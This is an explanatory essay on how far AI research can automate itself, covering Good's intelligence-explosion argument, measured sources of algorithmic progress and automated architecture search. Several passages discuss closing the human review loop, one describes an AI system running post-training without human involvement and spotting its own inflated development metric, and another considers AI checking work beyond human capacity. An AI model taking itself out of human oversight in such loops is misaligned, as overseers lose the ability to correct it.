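# Human insight in AI architecture and hardware, and how far AI research can automate itself

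## Self-improving AI and the people in the research loop

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of building their successors. People do the rest, including coming up with most of the key ideas for new kinds of neural network and for the chips that run them. Can AI improve itself while it relies on people for these ideas, or must it stop when the human ideas run out? Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to produce a better successor, which is in turn better at producing the next one. The process is "full" once no people take part in it.

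Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some leading laboratories apply it to any feedback from an AI system on the improvement of a model, while others reserve it for AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. The broader kind began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Nobody has publicly shown the fully autonomous kind, which is what politicians tend to mean. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was talking about AI that builds better models without human involvement when he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according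 to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Good's argument

The classic case for self-improvement comes from the mathematician Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in three steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
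2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, which could do the same in their turn.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Shorter quotations of the passage often leave out this condition, but Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity*.

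The argument depends on its second step. The conclusion follows if designing a machine is wholly an intellectual activity and a machine can take over all of it. Some of the work may not be intellectual. Somebody has to manufacture the chip, wait for the experiment to finish and find out how the product behaves in use, and a cleverer design does not eliminate the waiting. Other parts may be intellectual but the last that machines learn to do. Good avoided this difficulty by defining his machine as already better than everyone at everything. His argument does not cover a machine that outperforms people at much of the design work but depends on them for the rest, which is a fair description of the systems of 2026.

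In a sentence quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good credits machines with greater speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and people with greater imagination. He also held that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. On his account, then, the first round requires human insight, and later rounds can do without it only because of how he defined the machine. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Missing that date doesn't refute his argument, but it shows how long the first round can take.

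In a survey of 25 AI experts, all but two agreed that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The group was small, and they agreed only that this could happen. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation can go, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

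### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a team wants a language model to handle long documents more cheaply. The team has already made its first decision by choosing this question over many others.

The next step is an idea, in this case a change to the architecture, which is the set of operations a neural network performs and how they are connected. *Understanding AI*, by leerob, explains a current example, the mixture-of-experts design. A "router" inside the network sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to the sub-networks most relevant to it, so a model with 1 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) might use only 32 billion of them per token. The team's idea might be another router that picks which earlier passages of a document the model should use.

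Someone writes the code, and the team trains a few small models on the same data, with and without the change. If the new version scores slightly better, the idea may be good, or the random starting weights may have been lucky, or the settings may have suited the new version better. Interpreting the result means deciding which explanation to believe and whether another experiment is worth running.

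Then the team must decide what to scale up. Some changes help a small model but not a large one, and a large training run uses computing power that could have gone to another idea. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge which questions and ideas are worth testing before the results are known. If a team has twenty ideas and can test only three, a researcher with good taste picks three that include the best one.

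The full training run comes next. Its size is measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to set the weights. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. For a model with 32 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^13, or about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. If all 1 trillion parameters were active for every token, the total would be about 6 × 10^25, roughly thirty times as many.

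Finally, the team evaluates the model on test questions and safety, and compares it with its predecessor. If the new design reaches the old score with half the training compute, the team has made algorithmic progress, meaning that a given level of performance now takes less computation. The results help the team choose its next question, and the cycle starts again.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that AI agents in this cycle now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the long-document project, agents could do most of the coding, run the small experiments and perhaps contribute an idea. People would choose the question, decide what the ambiguous result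 meant and commit the computing power for the large run.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a compatible finding. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several frontier laboratories attribute a majority of their new code to AI, yet no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding covers only disclosed systems, and the researchers found no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated, which would be the most useful of these measures.

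In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw on a survey of 1,250 papers to offer an explanation for why automation reached the middle of the cycle first. They argue that every self-improvement loop depends on a signal that stands in for human judgement of what counts as better. They rank these signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work, and observe that self-improvement is strongest where the signal is strongest. Code has good signals because it either passes its tests or fails them, but a laboratory has no comparably easy way to check whether it asked the right question.

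Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that progress on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, does not imply progress in the other abilities that exponential self-improvement would require. The logic is sound, but research directions can also be checked, since a large training run eventually shows whether the idea behind it works. Such results are slow, expensive and rare, which makes them poor training material. Chen and colleagues therefore split the setting of directions into two problems. One is judging a proposed direction, which is a verification problem that better evaluators may help with. The other is the earlier step of choosing which directions to evaluate, and their ranking of signals does not help with that.

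Hardware develops in a slower cycle than software. Chip architects decide which calculations a new processor should do well. Engineers turn their specification into a circuit and then a physical layout, a factory produces the silicon, and technicians test the chips and install them in data centres. Each cycle takes years, and nobody can fix a flaw in finished silicon by editing a file and running it again. The architects also have to commit to a design before they know which neural networks the chip will run. People run this industry, and much of their work is physical and falls outside Good's second step.

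### What "self" an AI system improves

An AI system can improve several different things, and news of one says little about the others.

The harness is the easiest part to change. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working on tasks. For example, a harness might let a model open files, run a test suite and try again until the tests pass. An agent can rewrite this software itself, and people can read exactly what it changed. The gains can be considerable. Chen and colleagues cite LEVI, a system that searches for better programs, in which a stronger search procedure can substitute for a larger language model. They warn against crediting such gains to the model, whose weights don't change.

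Changing a model's weights takes training. A model may generate its own practice problems and learn from the answers that pass a check, and the improvement then persists in the model. The quality of the check limits how much the model can improve, because the model also learns from any bad answers that get through.

A better training method has a wider effect, because every later model can benefit from it. The coding agent AlphaEvolve is an early example. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reported that Google DeepMind designed the agent to improve algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on. Better hardware helps every model that runs on it, whatever the training method, but it has to be manufactured first.

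Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of human involvement. A person may review each change; an automatic signal may score the changes while people audit the outcome and control release; or, in a closed loop, the system may generate, validate and apply its own changes with no human review. They also separate bounded self-refinement, where the system improves against a fixed, external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, where it also alters the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers in their survey concern bounded self-refinement, with people auditing an automatic signal. Their survey is only a sample, however, and laboratories choose what to publish, so the most advanced work is the least likely to appear in it.

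The most complete automated research loop found in public is a project named A-Evolve-Training. An AI system ran all the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model, which is the training that follows the initial pass over a vast body of text. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep, without human involvement. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system noticed that its own development metric was reaching record highs while its external results stayed flat. From then on, it treated a high score on that metric as evidence against a candidate.

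That is interpretation of an awkward result, one of the steps that AISI assigns to people. But people had set the limits by specifying the objective and the space of changes the system could search. The work also didn't involve a new architecture, let alone a new chip.

### Three meanings of "precondition"

The claim that progress in architectures and hardware requires human insight can mean three things, and people who argue about it often have different meanings in mind.

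Two theoretical results that Chen and colleagues review set limits on AI systems closed off from the world, but neither shows that research needs human insight in principle, with no AI system ever able to supply a substitute. The first is an argument that language models which train on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they receive a continuing stream of outside signal or gain a capacity for building symbolic models. Under the modelling assumptions of the second, no finite amount of internal self-revision moves a system out of its current class of computation. Neither result requires the outside signal to come from a person, and an experiment, a proof checker or a measurement on a finished chip can supply it.

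This reading would be refuted, at least for architectures, if an AI system conceived a major architectural idea without human prompting and the idea held up in a full-scale training run. A long record of failures could not prove it, because the next system might succeed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum that it "remains to be seen" whether the loop can close without a human in it. In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, elsiejang1 quotes him and argues that no evidence can decide in advance between a recursive loop and a plateau. That is about right for the claim in principle, but too pessimistic about the two weaker readings, which can both be tested by measurement.

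One claim is only that AI research needs human insight now. AISI and RAND both support it, though they depend on what companies reveal. Experts differ on how long this need will last. Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that years of trying to get models to train and improve new AI systems had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replied in effect that companies are now much closer to those leaps. A laboratory could help settle the question by tracing each improvement in a new model to whoever or whatever first proposed it. It could also give agents and a mixed team of people and agents the same computing budget and broad goal, and see how much the people add.

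Simply counting human decisions would understate how much of AI research can be automated, because a company may keep a person in charge of a step that a machine could handle. Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, and a laboratory that did this would keep recording human decisions however capable its systems became. Counts of AI-written code overstate automation, because they measure the work of writing code more than the judgement behind it.

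People could also limit the speed of AI research even if AI could replace them at every task, as long as some of the work still takes human time. For example, if a ten-week project includes two weeks of human deliberation, it would still take two weeks even if agents did the rest instantly, so the project would be at most five times faster.

Laboratory records could test this by showing how long finished experiments wait for someone to decide what comes next, and whether work waits mainly for researchers or for chips. If it waits mainly for chips, human insight is not what holds progress back. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote in a letter to the prime minister that progress might be slowed by a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, or the inability of models to interpret ambiguous results on their own, which is the only one of the three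 that is a shortage of insight.

The same letter also raises the possibility that AI systems will produce more code and experiments than people can check, so companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. People would then do a smaller share of the work, and the cycle would speed up, even if no machine had become better at judging ideas.

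## What past gains in algorithms came from

The history of AI research offers some evidence of how much the field depends on insight. If most past gains came from a few inventions, an AI system that takes over the research will have to produce similar inventions. It could get far without any great ideas if the gains came instead from thousands of small adjustments or from more chips. Researchers have tried to find out where the gains came from by measuring algorithmic progress and tracing it to particular changes.

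### How to measure a better algorithm

Suppose an older method needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain score and a newer one needs 25. Researchers call the ratio, here four, the compute-equivalent gain of the newer method. They can rarely observe it directly, because few people train old and new methods to exactly the same score. Instead, they fit a curve to results from many models from different years and use it to estimate the gain.

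The curve is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the usual form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from real models.

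Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to this formula and so produced the first large estimate for language models. They assumed that better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, and that both effects grow exponentially from year to year. The fit gives a doubling time for "effective" parameters (T_N) and another for "effective" data (T_D). Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the doubling time for effective compute (T_C) follows:

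1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8.

The researchers collected over 400 models that had been tested on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two long-established text datasets. About 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information required to apply the formula. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted results for held-out models well. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or about 22,000 over the whole period. Growth in computing power improved the models even more than better algorithms did.

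The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, so it leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards. Its formula also tracks progress by date rather than by individual invention, so the fit would be the same whether a 22,000-fold gain came from one enormous discovery or a hundred small ones.

### The search for the 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gain by measuring the individual improvements behind it. They began with ablations, in which researchers remove one improvement from a modern model and measure how much more computation it needs to reach the same loss. They ran these on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind today's language models. It lets each token draw directly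 on all the earlier tokens in a passage. It replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text in order and carries a running summary forward.

The individual improvements were small. Changing where the network normalises, or rescales, its signals gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, gave 1.67. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

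Even these figures are too high. When the team removed four of the improvements from the transformer together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, but multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, but multiplication predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare removing improvements from a transformer to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap would overstate how much engines have improved.

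The paper also surveys published estimates for changes that were hard to test directly. These put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at about 2 times, from better data at no more than about 3 times, and from better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) at about 1.6 times. Multiplying these by the gains found in the ablations gives about 76 times, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

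Their proposed explanation is that some changes in method are scale-dependent innovations, meaning that their advantage grows as developers use more training computation. The team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate for each family. After subtracting 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid, they fitted a power law to the best results at each level of computation. The LSTM's remaining loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 and the modern transformer's with 0.093, so the gap between them widens with scale. At a remaining loss of 3.4 the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at the harder target of 2.5 it was 29 times as efficient. A transformer rebuilt with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed the exponent.

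Gundlach and colleagues identify one other large innovation of this kind, a better way to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model named Chinchilla that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team erred partly because they tested small models, where the two approaches perform about equally. The difference grows with scale but stays below tenfold across much of the range developers use. It is also unclear which approach the developers of many past models followed.

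Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 2023, following the trend in training compute among notable models (about 10^22 operations by that year). They could account for a 6,930-fold gain, according to the abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A later revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352 to the revised total, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain is half of a hundredfold gain. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the revised total, and the transformer and Chinchilla together for 88%.

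These totals depend on a long extrapolation. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, points out in an essay for the research institute Epoch AI that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions concern compute budgets about five orders of magnitude larger, so small errors in the slope can change the totals greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap.

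The rough agreement with the 22,000-fold figure is weak support, because that figure is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most chips also have the best methods, the fit can attribute gains to the wrong cause. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this may reduce the estimated progress about tenfold. If the total were only 2,200-fold, the gains Gundlach and colleagues accounted for would exceed it. Their finding about how the gain divides is more robust than their estimate of its size, because the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in all their sensitivity tests.

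### How one invention can look like steady progress

Scale dependence also changes what a yearly rate of progress means, as the fitted curves show. With C for the number of training operations, the loss above the unavoidable 1.9 is:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer with older components: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

To find the transformer's advantage, set the two losses equal and solve for the computation that the LSTM needs. Dividing this by the transformer's own computation gives the gain:

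gain = 7.7 × 10^(−5) × C^0.328

where C is now the transformer's budget. Suppose someone invents the transformer in year 0, trains one with 10^18 operations, and never improves the method again. Budgets then grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, so they rise tenfold about every 1.6 years.

| Year | Transformer's budget (operations) | LSTM budget for the same loss | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the first transformer |
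|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 6 × 10^19 | 60 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 | 1 |
| 4.9 | 10^21 | 6 × 10^23 | 600 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 1 |

In this example, nobody has a new idea after year 0, so there is no progress measured against the first transformer. The gain over the LSTM still rises by about 59% a year, which looks like steady discovery. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar contrast for a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, which improve by about 63% a year against LSTMs and not at all against ordinary transformers. The 2024 data were not enough to tell whether this was happening, because versions of Ho and colleagues' formula in which the exponents differ or change over time fitted almost as well as the version they chose.

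Progress on a fixed compute budget is therefore slower than the headline rates suggest. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates this from figures in an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as budgets grew, doubling about every 7 months. If everyone had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the transformer. The slower rate matters for any self-improvement loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

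Forethought also argues that the paper by Gundlach and colleagues understates how much the gains depend on scale. The paper gave mixture-of-experts designs a constant gain of 2. One later estimate is 7 at 10^22 operations, and another is 20 at 10^20. These estimates disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it keeps growing with scale.

### The case for many small refinements

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every frontier AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", which are improvements that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Many reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2 and a few by about 10. He guessed that together they made training around four times as efficient each year.

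*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that quotes him at length, disputes this. It argues that, apart from the transformer and well-chosen settings, the core learning method has improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. A rate near fourfold a year would compound to a factor of thousands over seven years. The essay suggests that laboratories may count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because of problems connecting them. When its engineers get back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider would see a company with more chips and unchanged software.

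The essay's author admits having no experience training language models, while Amodei can see methods that his company does not publish. Gundlach and colleagues could test only published techniques from before 2024. Still, their finding that improvements don't multiply is a good reason to distrust any total reached by multiplying a list of them.

The small refinements may still matter more than their efficiency figures suggest. Several keep training stable, and others, such as FlashAttention, save time and memory without reducing the number of operations. A developer who cannot keep a very large run stable, or cannot fit it into memory, gets none of the transformer's advantage at that scale, yet the calculation above attributes all of that advantage to the transformer. Some of the 352-fold gain is therefore probably due to engineers who made large runs possible, and no ablation on a 3.6-million-parameter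 model could show how much.

### Better data

Past gains may also have come from changes in the text that models are trained on. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to make it good at what benchmarks test. Millidge notes that Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that ability.

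Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known training recipe and a public body of text, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the texts ranged from OpenWebText (pages linked by Reddit users) to UltraFineWeb (text filtered for usefulness by a trained classifier). Training losses aren't comparable between models trained on different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

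This result conflicts less with the case for the transformer than it seems to, because the two studies measured different gains. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest architectural change. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same data and measured loss on that data, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data.

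Again the gains did not multiply. By Patel and Han's figures, data improved efficiency by a factor of 1.51 a year and recipes by 1.24, which would give 1.87 if they combined fully. Moving from the oldest data and recipe to the newest gave 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years rather than 44-fold.

The importance of data at the frontier is less certain. Patel and Han note that a small model has limited capacity and so gains a lot from careful data selection, while a large one can take in almost everything and still learn what is useful. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at low budgets and does harm at high ones. But the experiment left out artificial data and data bought from human experts, both of which are central to current practice. Ho's essay reports that companies spend billions of dollars a year on data, which shows how much they value it but not how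 much computation it saves.

Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides a rough check on these explanations. Training a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks costs about $73 with nanochat, compared with about $43,000 for the original training run in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for software tuned to the chips and 8 for better data. The paper's author chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that costs could have fallen this much with a modest contribution from learning methods.

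### Why the estimates differ so much

Newer estimates of the total are higher than the one from 2024. The best known comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025. Benchmarks soon become too easy to tell good models apart, so the team placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Each model m has a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, and the predicted score is:

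score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

With capability on one scale, the team could estimate how much less computation later models needed to reach the same level. Their main method gave a sixfold reduction a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold across model families, according to a table of estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter. Two other methods gave tenfold and twentyfold reductions.

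The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives about 60. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

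| Source | Performance held constant | Period | Yearly fall in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Loss, extrapolated from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | Models up to 2025 | 6× (2× to 50×) |
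| MIRI | A combined benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers find ways to reach an existing level of capability with less compute. They can use the leading models to do this through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Distillation reduces the compute needed for a known capability but doesn't help anyone reach a new one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of catch-up progress usually count only the small model's training, so they record a gain of over thirtyfold that depended on the large model.

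MIRI's figure and, to some extent, the December 2025 one also include gains from post-training. Training models to reason at length was by itself worth about a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Both figures also use benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests. A commenter on the full MIRI post accepted as reasonable that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but argued that the cost of reaching a given capability falls more slowly.

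The estimates are also noisy because few developers publish their training compute, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the computation. Extrapolating from those two models would imply a fivefold gain each month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

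Ho's own best guess for yearly efficiency gains, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He doubts that new algorithms could account for such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly gains would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, and the two designs do not look different enough for that. He concludes that better data and innovations whose benefits depend on scale are both important. He thinks scale dependence cannot explain everything, because models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

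### Insight and the size of a gain

None of these studies records who had each idea or how. The factor of 352 for the transformer measures the gain from switching to it at 2023 compute budgets, and would be the same whether the design came from one person's sudden insight or a long search through alternatives.

A large gain does not necessarily require much insight. The Chinchilla correction mattered a great deal to anyone planning a large training run, and it came from measuring the best balance of model size and training data more carefully. It took until 2022 partly because the measurement needed many expensive runs, and because the error mattered little until models became large. An AI system with enough computing power for experiments could plausibly have found it by systematic search. Such a search may also find improvements in data. Patel and Han report a comment by Ryan Greenblatt,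 an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could test many of the historical improvements just by training on different data and comparing the results.

More computation can also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had found the transformer by 2026. At large scale, even a badly built transformer would then beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, so researchers could hardly overlook it. In 2017 the advantage was smaller and took more judgement to see.

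That help comes only after someone has paid for the large experiment. Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. An idea that would help only in a large run may also look worthless in a small one. Choosing which unimpressive results deserve a large run takes research taste, and it is hard to tell from published work how often people choose well, because few of the failed ideas are published.

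The record also ends too early to compare people with machines. The period Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct stops in 2023, before AI agents could run research experiments of substantial length. People therefore supplied nearly all the ideas in that period, and would have done so whether the ideas needed human insight or only needed somebody to try them.

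## How new architectures are found, by people and by automated search

People designed the transformer, which accounts for most of the measured efficiency gain up to 2023. Computer programs have searched for better architectures since about 2016, and in recent searches language models write the candidate designs. These systems now do some of the work that people did for the transformer, though people still set up every search described below.

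### How people found the transformer

The transformer grew out of years of work on recurrent neural networks and attention, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Recurrent translation systems of the early 2010s read a sentence word by word, compressed it into one list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent network, so that it could draw on every word of the original as it wrote each new word and give more weight to the relevant ones. Two years later, a team at Google built a small model that compared pairs of sentences using attention without recurrence.

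Jakob Uszkoreit, a member of that team, proposed replacing recurrence with attention altogether. He and seven colleagues published the result in 2017 as *Attention Is All You Need*. Each token in a transformer produces a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The network compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of each value to take in:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

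Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Dividing by √d also took some insight. Longer keys tend to produce larger scores, and when scores are very large, softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token, which leaves the network little to learn from. The team suspected this problem, so they scaled the scores down.

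According to a footnote in the paper, Uszkoreit had the initial idea, and Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling and "multi-head" attention, in which several attention operations run side by side. Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants", and two other team members built software that made the experiments much faster. The team settled many of the details by trial and error. For example, translations scored 0.9 points lower on the standard BLEU scale with a single head than with the best setting, but too many heads also lowered the score.

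The larger transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), which is little computing power by today's standards. But the hardware still influenced the design, because a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits GPUs, while a recurrent network has to process them in order.

Some later improvements came without a theory of why they worked. In 2020, Shazeer introduced several new activation functions and credited their success to "divine benevolence". Many language models now use one of them, SwiGLU.

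### Why most improvements don't carry over

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, but few have been widely adopted. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase. They compared each with a baseline of 223 million parameters, using the same training settings and, where possible, the same number of parameters or operations. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small changes, such as new activation functions, or changes that added parameters or slowed the model down. Other changes that helped, including mixture-of-experts designs, had been developed in the same codebase the team used for testing.

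The failures probably happened because many of the original gains depended on details of the code or the settings. Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed, so a good design that needed different ones would also have failed. Coding mistakes probably weren't the cause. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions of them, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct.

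In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starts to see how much scores vary by chance. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only two modifications clearly beat the unmodified model. One of these failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. This team didn't tune the settings for each modification either.

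The study also found that tests that need little compute can be misleading when comparing designs. Replacing softmax with another function, the sigmoid, raised the model's loss by only 2.4% over the baseline but cut its accuracy by 16 percentage points. A search based only on loss would have rated the two designs as nearly equal.

Most ideas from human experts fail, then, even after publication. An automated search that produces mostly failures is not necessarily worse at having ideas.

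### How an automated search works

Suppose a team wants a better ten-layer network and allows five possible operations in each layer. The search space then contains 5^10, or nearly 10 million, possible designs. A proposer picks designs to try. It may pick at random, alter designs that have done well, or use a neural network that learns which choices tend to score highly. The search tests each candidate using little compute, usually by briefly training a small version. It keeps the best candidates, often as starting points for the next round, and the team trains a few winners at a larger size.

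The larger trial is necessary because selection favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. If 1,000 candidates are all as good as the baseline, and luck changes each score with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the top candidate will still look about 0.65 points better.

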